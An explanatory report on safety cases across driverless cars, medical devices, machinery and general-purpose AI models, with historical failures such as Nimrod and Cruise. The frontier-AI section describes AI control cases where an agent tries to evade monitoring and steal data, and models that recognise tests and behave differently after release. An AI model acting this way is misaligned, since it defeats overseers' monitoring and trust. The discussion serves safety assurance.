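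Fleet-wide failures are new to vehicle regulation. A worn brake fails in one car, but a software fault or a lost connection can affect every car at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and the blackout caused a surge of such requests. Each request was reasonable by itself, so a safety case that considers one car at a time could easily miss that prompt help depends on how many other cars need it at that moment. Britain has proposed considering requirements for cars that do not receive expected remote support, and the Commission's proposed recovery plan would address failures across a fleet.

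End-to-end driving systems may cause the most trouble for the structure of the safety case. In these systems, a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to move. In a system made of separate parts, engineers can retrain the traffic-light detector and keep most of the evidence about lane keeping. If they retrain an end-to-end model on more scenes of roadworks, its behaviour at pedestrian crossings may change too, and they may be unable to predict whether it will.

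Japan's paper on end-to-end systems notes that their decisions are hard to interpret, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. The last difficulty conflicts directly with the duty to explain collisions during testing. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text. In the meantime, manufacturers can apply for approval of end-to-end systems under the general rules. They will probably have to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle and on independent safeguards, such as an emergency braking system that does not use the same model.

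Britain and its vehicle approval agency have also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, as regulators already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers, and authorities would not have to reassess it for each vehicle. However, the safety claim depends on each car's brakes, sensor positions and weight. Suppliers might also withhold information that a carmaker needs for its own case, and legal responsibility for a crash could be unclear.

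### How national regimes differ

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving in addition to type approval, and a company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It must also assess every year how the vehicles on the road compare with these principles and publish its conclusions.

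An annual assessment is a useful check because it does not depend on whether anyone understood the manufacturer's argument, but it will be weak at first. There are about three deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres on British roads. At that rate, a fleet of 500 cars that each drive 50,000 km a year, 25 million km in total, would cause a death about once in 13 years. Even a fleet ten times as dangerous would have almost an even chance of going a year without one. For several years the government will therefore have to rely on injuries, traffic offences and near misses.

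The Act also makes it an offence for the responsible company to give false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information. Californian officials accused the robotaxi company Cruise of withholding information after a crash in 2023. An authority that relies on a safety case needs this kind of protection because most of the evidence comes from the company it regulates.

Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving system against detailed specifications, and the manufacturer must have a safety management system and report data from the vehicles' use. A 2026 amendment adds separate specifications for automated valet parking. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate Regulation No. 185 into its type-approval system, which would extend the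 safety-case approach to cars that still need a driver to take over.

China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. In January, the Chinese representative told the UN drafting body that the national rules were based on the draft model text but had additional and more detailed provisions. Detailed rules are easier for authorities to apply uniformly and give manufacturers less room to define their own comparison driver. They also go out of date sooner when the technology changes.

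The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. Only the general standards apply, and federal law requires them to be specific and objective. Sidley points out that the UN text is not specific or objective in that sense. A federal standard based on safety cases would be hard to write because two engineers could disagree about whether a car complied.

NHTSA is therefore working on voluntary guidance. It opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter. Possible chapters include the safety case, the safety management system, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. Comments close on 31 July 2027, so complete guidance is unlikely before then. Manufacturers could ignore the guidance, though it might influence courts and insurers. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand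 NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles.

The binding federal duty on companies is to report crashes involving automated driving, under a standing order from NHTSA. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious ones. The agency can use the reports to look for defects and order a recall. It receives much of the information that a European authority would, but has no approved safety case to compare it with. A series of crashes at junctions might show that the cars are dangerous, but not whether the manufacturer had ever claimed that they could handle junctions.

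States decide whether automated vehicles may operate. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes them as the main regulators of these vehicles on public roads, because they control testing, deployment, insurance and enforcement. But a state motor vehicle department has even fewer staff able to evaluate a new driving model every few weeks than a federal agency does.

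### How companies use their own safety cases

American companies wrote safety cases for their driverless vehicles although no federal rule required them to. In late 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. An outside audit can show that Waymo follows its published method and that the method meets recognised standards. But Waymo does not disclose the targets it uses to decide on releases. Because it did not publish the safety case either, outsiders still cannot tell how strong the evidence was for any particular release.

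Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, has published the structure of its safety case but not the supporting evidence. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five groups of claims support it, one of which concerns continuous improvement, including monitoring after launch.

Before its first launch, Aurora regularly gave investors a percentage for how complete its safety case was, weighted across the claims for the route between Dallas and Houston. In October 2024 it postponed the launch from the end of that year to April 2025 because it still had validation work to do. The delay is a good sign, since a safety case that never delays anything is probably a formality. But completeness is a poor measure of safety, because a lorry with a 99% complete case is not close to ready if the missing 1% is the claim that it stops for a broken-down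 car at night.

Aurora announced in spring 2025 that it had finished the safety case for the route and begun driverless deliveries. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the lorries, asked for a person in the driver's seat because some parts of the vehicle were prototypes. Aurora agreed but maintained that the lorry could drive safely without one. The disagreement may have had little to do with the driving software, but no authority had the job of examining the evidence and deciding between the two companies.

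## Medical devices, machinery and general-purpose AI models

The drafters of the UN vehicle rules have not yet decided when a new version of a driving system needs an authority's review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has partly settled this question for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a list of planned changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes later without asking again.

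### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

Manufacturers normally have to file a new submission before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If a device learns from data, its maker then has to file often or leave the software as it is. In December 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes three parts. The invented hospital robots are not medical devices, but a plan for them might look like this:

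| Part | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether they reach every device or only some | Retrain the navigation policy every three months on recordings from the same 20 hospitals |
| Modification protocol | The methods for making, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks | 30,000 trial encounters without a contact, then release in two hospitals |
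| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Recordings from crowded wards might teach the robots to pass too close to people elsewhere |

Most of the detail is in the protocol, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The manufacturer compares each new version with the previous version and also with the original device, to catch a slow decline in performance.

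If a version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and drop the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, a bad version with a 20% chance of passing each test would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

The plan authorises a change only together with the method for testing it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software for adjusting ventilators, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard to judge the results, so it needs a new submission. In another, a retrained intensive-care alarm turns out to predict a patient's decline before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the plan because the FDA never reviewed a method for testing predictions.

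A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission first, and changing the plan itself usually does too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version from before any planned changes, to guard against unreviewed changes spreading to other products.

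### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it with a plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1 with a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses version 1 alone if any of these are missing.

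The researchers, some of them from IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 identified 34. Of the 217 patients without it, version 2 correctly classified 191 and version 1 188. The versions gave different results for ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. The three additional patients identified could be chance, but the plan required only evidence that version 2 was at most ten percentage points worse on either measure. The confidence intervals ruled out a loss of more than about one point.

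A ten-point margin is generous for software that finds 41% of cases, because it allows a fall to 31%, which would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the software now recognises. IMVARIA based the margin on the uncertainty in version 1's results, so a small original study led to a loose limit on later versions. Reusing the same 300 test patients for one update does little harm, but a company that tested 20 versions on them and released the best would be choosing partly on luck.

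Such plans are still the exception. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 had one, and 15 of those were in radiology. Some plans cover several kinds of change. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that Beacon Biosignals, which makes software that identifies sleep stages, can change its signal processing, machine-learning model and quality checks under one plan.

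A plan covers the changes a manufacturer makes, but the conditions in which a device is used can change without anyone planning it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. Software that misses slightly more tumours each year after hospitals replace their scanners might never appear there. The FDA expects manufacturers with a plan to monitor safety and performance, but they would have to act on a decline only if the plan set a threshold for it.

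### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

The FDA also has experience with safety cases, which it calls assurance cases. Between 2005 and 2009 the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls of the pumps in the same period. Many of the problems came from software faults and confusing controls. In 2010 the FDA proposed that manufacturers include an assurance case in their submissions, and its final 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, recommends one.

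A nurse who means to set a pump to 5.0 millilitres an hour might type 50. A test report may show that the software warns about rates above 40. An assurance case also needs an argument, supported by tests with nurses, that a nurse who hears dozens of warnings in a shift will notice this one. The FDA's guidance covers hazards from software, electrical faults, the environment and the way people use the pump.

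It is hard to tell from public records whether the safety cases have prevented injuries. Reports to the FDA do not show how many pumps were in use or for how long, so a fall in reports could mean safer pumps, fewer pumps or less reporting. Serious problems have continued. The manufacturer BD halted most sales of its Alaris pump in 2020 after software faults, and the FDA cleared an updated version only in July 2023.

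The FDA reviews an assurance case as part of a submission. A manufacturer that keeps the case current between submissions does so for its own use. A change control plan could make the updated case more useful to the agency. The plan already has to link every change to the tests that support it, and the assurance case could link those tests to the safety claims that depend on them. A reviewer could then see that retraining the alarm software affects the claim about nurses as well as the claim about accuracy.

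Updated evidence can keep a changed device legally on sale if the FDA has authorised both the change and the test beforehand, but it can't extend the authorisation to a new use.

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The Act defines this assessment as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements for high-risk systems (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers of software for most of the listed uses, such as recruitment, do the assessment themselves. For a regulated product such as a medical device, the assessment is part of the procedure that product law already requires, which often involves a notified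 body.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, postponed them. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason to sell before the deadline and then avoid significant redesigns. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the requirements for years, while a competing tool significantly redesigned after the deadline to correct unfair rankings would have to meet them.

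Once a system has passed its assessment, the provider needs a new one only after a substantial modification. A change counts as one if it alters the system's intended purpose. It also counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance. For software that ranks job applicants, this would probably work as follows:

| Invented change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
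|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining within limits set out in the first assessment | No | The provider planned it |
| An unplanned new model that ranks people with career breaks lower | Probably | It affects compliance with the requirements on data and accuracy |
| Use of the same rankings to choose whom to dismiss | Yes | The purpose is new |
| A new layout for the results page | Probably not | Compliance stays the same |

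Article 43(4) explicitly applies the exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider has to determine the changes to the system and its performance in advance and record them in the technical documentation. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail this takes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. "The provider will retrain the model when new data become available" describes a change in advance but sets no limit on how the system may behave afterwards. The FDA's three-part plan is the obvious model, because it adds tests and pass marks. However, an FDA reviewer reads the plan before the first sale. A recruitment-software provider that assesses itself may be the only one to judge whether its plan is too broad.

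EU medical device law also has its own test for significant changes, so a retrained model could be a planned change under the AI Act and still need a new assessment as a device. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose AI model never changes. A proposed reform would add change control plans to device law, but these would help only with changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

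Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to evaluate whether it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the documents that support the first assessment already describe how the provider will look for evidence against it. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The Act does not require a threshold tied to a particular claim, which is what makes a safety performance indicator useful. A provider could therefore collect data for years without having decided which result would show that the system no longer complies.

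A maintained safety case could serve as the core of the technical documentation, but not as all of it. The Act requires providers to keep this documentation up to date and to include the risk management system, test results, changes over the system's life and the monitoring plan. A good safety case contains all of these and explains how they fit together. But the Act's requirements go beyond safety. Recruitment software can violate an applicant's rights without injuring anyone, so its provider would need to add claims about discrimination, transparency and human oversight. The provider would also have to keep every old version of the case.

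Under the AI Act, a provider may have to correct or withdraw a system if new evidence indicates that it doesn't comply, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment even when the evidence is favourable.

### Machinery and robots

In the EU, the hypothetical hospital robots would fall mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation so that they apply from 2 August 2028. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the duties on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reports among those to transfer. In the meantime, machine makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to Eurogip's *Machinery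 Regulation 2023/1230*.

The Machinery Regulation already has some rules for learned behaviour. A machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time. Its maker must also enable a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, covering five years after each upload. These rules fit a safety case well. The map that keeps the hypothetical robots out of unsurveyed corridors is evidence that they stay within their movement space, and the log lets investigators match an injury to a software version.

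If a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function, a third party has to take part in the conformity assessment. It is unclear whether this rule covers a policy that stays fixed on the ward but is updated every three months. The robot maker's own safety case relies on the policy to keep dangerous approaches rare, so the maker can't tell the authority that the policy has no safety function just because a separate scanner and a simple controller stop the robot before it hits anyone.

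The Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. A physical or digital change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the remedy involves certain measures. These are guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If an unplanned update doubles the robots' rate of contact with people and the remedy is to retrain the policy, the update is not a substantial modification on a literal reading, even though twice as many people may be hurt. The manufacturer would still have to correct a machine that no longer meets the safety requirements, so the definition mainly affects whether anyone assesses the update beforehand.

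Standards fill in much of the detail, because a machine that meets a recognised standard benefits from a presumption that it complies with the law. No single standard fits the hospital robots well:

- ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the cells they work in, and its requirements mostly concern matters such as speed, force and stopping.
- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. Tests of their detection systems use cylinders about the size of a lower leg and of a person lying down. The standard leaves out the additional hazards of places open to the public, such as a hospital corridor at visiting time.
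- ISO 13482 covers personal care robots and dates from 2014, before learned navigation policies were common.

A cylinder test works for a scanner with fixed rules because the scanner will detect the same cylinder next month. The test is much weaker evidence about a learned policy, which could detect the cylinder every time but fail to detect a person bending over to tie a shoe. Retraining could also change either result. A standard could specify how makers choose test cases and when they must repeat them, much as the FDA's protocol does.

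Humanoid robots add a problem that better software testing can't solve. Cutting the power stops a robot on wheels, but it may make a robot that balances on two legs fall on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Such a robot needs a controlled movement to stop safely. If a learned policy performs that movement, each update to the policy can change how well the emergency stop works, so the maker can no longer treat the stop as fixed evidence. ARC-2, the draft scheme for withdrawing a robot's permission, has the same difficulty with a robot that is lifting a patient.

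A maker can be required to correct or withdraw a machine because of updated evidence, but no rule yet allows a maintained safety case alone to renew or extend a machine's conformity.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models can write software, answer medical questions or control other programs, so they have no single intended use that an authority could certify. Proposals for safety cases therefore start with a particular harm. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The scope, which serves as the operational design domain, might cover one version of a model, available only to a company's own staff and without internet access.

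The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has worked with outside researchers on several safety case templates. One is for arguing that a model cannot cause a given harm. For cyberattacks, the developer describes who might attack and how, chooses test tasks that such an attacker must complete, and shows that the model fails them even when experts try hard to make it succeed. This is the simplest kind of case, but it no longer holds once a more capable model passes the tests. Better prompts or tools can also invalidate it without any change to the model.

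Another template, a 2025 sketch of an AI control safety case by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, assumes that the model might try to do harm and argues that safeguards would stop it. Its example is an AI agent inside a company that could try to steal data. A red team, which plays the attacker, makes the model try as hard as it can to evade the company's monitoring. The developer then has to argue that the red team attacked at least as well as the model would, and that the safeguards work as well in daily use as in the test. The first claim becomes harder to support with each new model, because the red team has to keep up with it.

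In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) apply continuous updating to safety cases for general-purpose AI models. They borrow safety performance indicators from self-driving cars and tie them to claims in a safety case template about cyberattacks, so that software can flag the claims a new result affects. But developers have mostly used safety cases for release decisions, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise this narrower use.

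Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as published in 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. No outside authority has an equivalent role, whereas under the UN vehicle rules an authority reviews the safety case before it approves the vehicle.

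A developer could keep some claims in a safety case current quite easily. For example, if it claimed that it could halt any running job within a minute, it could test this every week and after every change to its systems. A claim that a model has no harmful intentions is much harder to recheck.

### What the law requires of model developers

American state laws regulate developers' procedures but do not require approval of their models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and explain material changes to the framework.

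New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further than either. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

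An audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies, so an auditor may find that a company perfectly followed a framework that required little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, and even the best earned only about a third of the available score. An audit would be more informative if the company had to publish claims that could turn out to be false, such as "We can halt any job within a minute" rather than "We take appropriate measures to maintain control."

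The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case that is kept up to date. The AI Act imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives providers a way to show compliance. For each such model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and naming foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They have to update the report when something undermines the justification, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both this code and the Californian law.

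The required conditions resemble defeaters that a developer writes down in advance. If a developer argues in its report that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon, for instance, one condition might be that a new tool lets the model plan laboratory work. But the code does not require software to detect such a change or a threshold that triggers a decision, so the update depends on someone at the company noticing the change and admitting that it matters.

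### Why harm rates are harder to estimate

The maker of the hospital robots can count encounters and estimate how many end in injury. A developer of a general-purpose model can count requests, but a request is a poor unit of exposure because a million requests for recipes provide almost no evidence about cyberattacks. The harm may also happen months later and far away, after several people have acted on the model's answer, and investigators may never learn that a model was involved.

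People who misuse a model also differ from visitors in a corridor, who don't study a robot's blind spots and share what they find. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts. If 10,000 curious users each try once, about one succeeds. An attacker who can make 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and when one attacker finds a method that works reliably, others can copy it. The average failure rate is then a poor measure of the risk.

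The worst harms are also too rare to measure directly. Suppose a developer claims that a model will cause at most one catastrophe in 1,000 years, but the true rate is one in ten years. The model would still have about a 90% chance of causing none in its first year. By then the developer will probably have replaced it with a more capable model, for which the clean year is weak evidence. The robots' maker can partly solve this problem by counting close passes. AI developers can count attempts to evade safeguards or escapes from a test environment, but nobody knows how many of these events to expect for each catastrophe.

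Tests before release are also limited because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently after release. A robot's navigation policy can perform worse in a real corridor than in a trial, but not because it recognised the trial as a test.

Despite these problems, developers can make claims that evidence can refute. Most of these claims will be about safeguards and capabilities, and inferring a rate of harm from them will depend on judgement.

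No authority certifies general-purpose AI models, so there is no certificate to renew or revoke when the evidence is updated. In the EU, however, updated evidence can lead the Commission to demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

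## What the record of safety cases shows

AI developers and vehicle regulators took up safety cases largely because the nuclear, offshore and military sectors had used them for decades, but long use doesn't prove that they prevent accidents. The best evidence comes from Britain's offshore oil industry, where every installation had to have a safety case by the end of 1995. Even there, nobody has managed to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of other changes.

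### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea after workers restarted it. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp explain in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that the rules of the time prescribed details, so companies had little reason to assess the dangers of their own platforms. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, which moved regulation from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and required each operator to write a safety case.

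HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared the risk on 13 installations before and after the improvements planned in their safety cases. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, about 70%. These are the operators' own estimates, and they assume that all the planned work gets done. HSE used these 13 cases because they contained enough numbers. Three old platforms, where commercial plans were also driving the work, accounted for 82% of the reduction. The published figures imply that the risk on the other ten installations fell by roughly half.

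Studies of actual events have different weaknesses. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements*, an industry association credited its members' safety spending with a 44% fall in injury frequency between 1988–89 and 1993–94. But most of that period came before the safety case rules, which took effect at the end of May 1993, and the baseline is the year of the disaster. Acheampong and colleagues found that oil and gas leaks declined significantly from 1995 to 2011, after controlling for factors such as water depth and installation age. Their data begin after the rules took effect, so they can't show whether leaks were already declining or would have declined without safety cases.

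Since 1996, independent experts have had to verify an installation's safety-critical parts. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* estimated what would have happened under the older system of certificates, but couldn't isolate the effect of the change from other influences.

Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases reduce them. If a disaster happened on average once in 20 years without safety cases, and safety cases halved that rate, the chance of 20 years without a disaster would rise only from 37% to 61%. A disaster-free 20 years would therefore be weak evidence either way.

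The most convincing evidence is the changes HSE's assessors required. By March 1995 they had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept a case, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Some led to better fire protection for escape routes. Oil & Gas Journal reported 22 major engineering changes made while HSE was approving 219 cases. HSE refused none of the 225 cases it assessed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, but it accepted many only after operators had committed to major improvements. The acceptance rate alone would therefore make the assessment look like a formality.

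In HSE's evaluation, 72% of 1,102 surveyed offshore workers also felt more confident about their safety because their installation needed an accepted safety case. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was an instruction from HSE to the company, so some of that confidence rested on a misunderstanding.

The Piper Alpha oil platform had no safety case when it exploded in 1988. The night shift didn't know that the day shift had removed a pump's safety valve, so a safety case would have had to track maintenance hour by hour to warn them.

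### The Nimrod safety case

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is the most detailed account of a failed safety case. On 2 September 2006 the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked into a bay the crew couldn't reach and ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

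The safety case was 18 months old. It had taken almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority lists what it got wrong:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout flights |
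| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |
| No mention of the fuel valve just in front of the bay | Fuel had already escaped from it during refuelling and run back into the fuselage |

The leak rate is the easiest of these to check. Taken literally, a rate of one leak per million flying hours would produce one leak per fortnight only if the fleet flew 26 million hours a year. Twenty aircraft flying continuously would log about 175,000. Anyone who compared the maintenance records with the safety case would have seen that the claim was wrong by a factor of roughly 150 or more.

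Three organisations could have made that comparison. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the case. A Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how each of them failed:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the duct, and deliberately did not disclose this at the handover meetings in 2004.
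- The project team delegated the work to a fairly junior person, didn't read the reports carefully, and later rated the duct's fire risk "tolerable".
- QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

All three assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. But the manufacturer had added air-to-air refuelling as a permanent feature only in about 1989, so more than half of that record came before one of the modifications that led to the fire. The engineers and crews who knew about the leaks had no part in the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that few of them knew it existed. Full access to it was possible only from one computer terminal at BAE Systems.

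Continuous updating would probably have caught some of these errors. A safety performance indicator for coupling leaks would have exceeded its threshold almost immediately. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which should have reopened the claims about that duct. But no data feed would have revealed that the fire suppression system didn't exist, because somebody had to look inside the bay or ask a mechanic who had. Any alert would also have gone to a project team that had not read the existing reports.

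According to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and a new independent airworthiness authority. He wanted the armed forces to write short safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

### Driverless cars

Companies keep most of their safety cases for driverless cars private, so outsiders can test only their public claims and the claims that any such case would need. Crash reports and recalls in the United States have contradicted several:

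| Claim | What happened | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a collision, the car moves only if it is safe to do so | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 | Cruise staff knew within hours | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits; Cruise recalled 950 cars |
| The car avoids fixed objects | Waymo cars hit gates and chains at low speed from 2022 | A federal investigation began in May 2024 | Waymo updated the software in late 2024 and recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 |
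| The car stops for school buses | Waymo cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin in autumn 2025 | A video and the buses' own cameras | Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 |
| The car stays in its lane near junctions | Zoox cars crossed the centre line 62 times from August to December 2025 | Zoox's own monitoring | Zoox recalled 332 cars in December 2025 |

In September 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in similar conditions. On 2 October, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise car's software mistook this for a side impact. The car then pulled over, as its designers intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed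 the impact and stopped to investigate.

Cruise estimated in its recall filing that such a crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of seeing at least one was between 5% and 39%. A monitor that counted such crashes could not have given a warning. A search in simulation might have given one if somebody had thought to include a person under the car. A defeater in the safety case, such as "the car misjudges what it has hit", might also have done so.

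More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but its first written report to the federal regulator left it out. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Staff had the video, so updating the safety case would have been easy the morning after the crash, but the company didn't pass on what it knew.

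The school buses are a harder test for monitoring because Waymo's general safety claim may well have been true throughout. The company responded to the investigation by pointing out that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Nobody was hurt in the bus incidents. But a low crash rate does not show that the cars stop for school buses, which they must do to protect children who may run into the road. The Austin school district counted 19 violations by late November using cameras on its buses. Waymo's own logs are unlikely to flag these violations, because a car that has misjudged a bus's signals usually records the encounter as normal.

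Zoox found its own problem before any crash, which is how continuous updating should work. The recall still came more than three months after the first case Zoox identified. These four examples include only failures that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many false claims remain undetected.

### Criticisms and replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave saw the same tendency in military safety cases and wanted to rename them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

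In a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson accepts that no rigorous evidence shows whether safety cases work, since it is hard to prove that they prevented something that did not happen. But he says that experienced practitioners understand the other problems and that mature regimes, such as Britain's, have mostly dealt with them. The offshore assessments support this reply to some extent. Nimrod weakens it, because Britain already had decades of experience with safety cases in other industries when the armed forces made the same mistakes. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had also heard many of the criticisms that Haddon-Cave later made.

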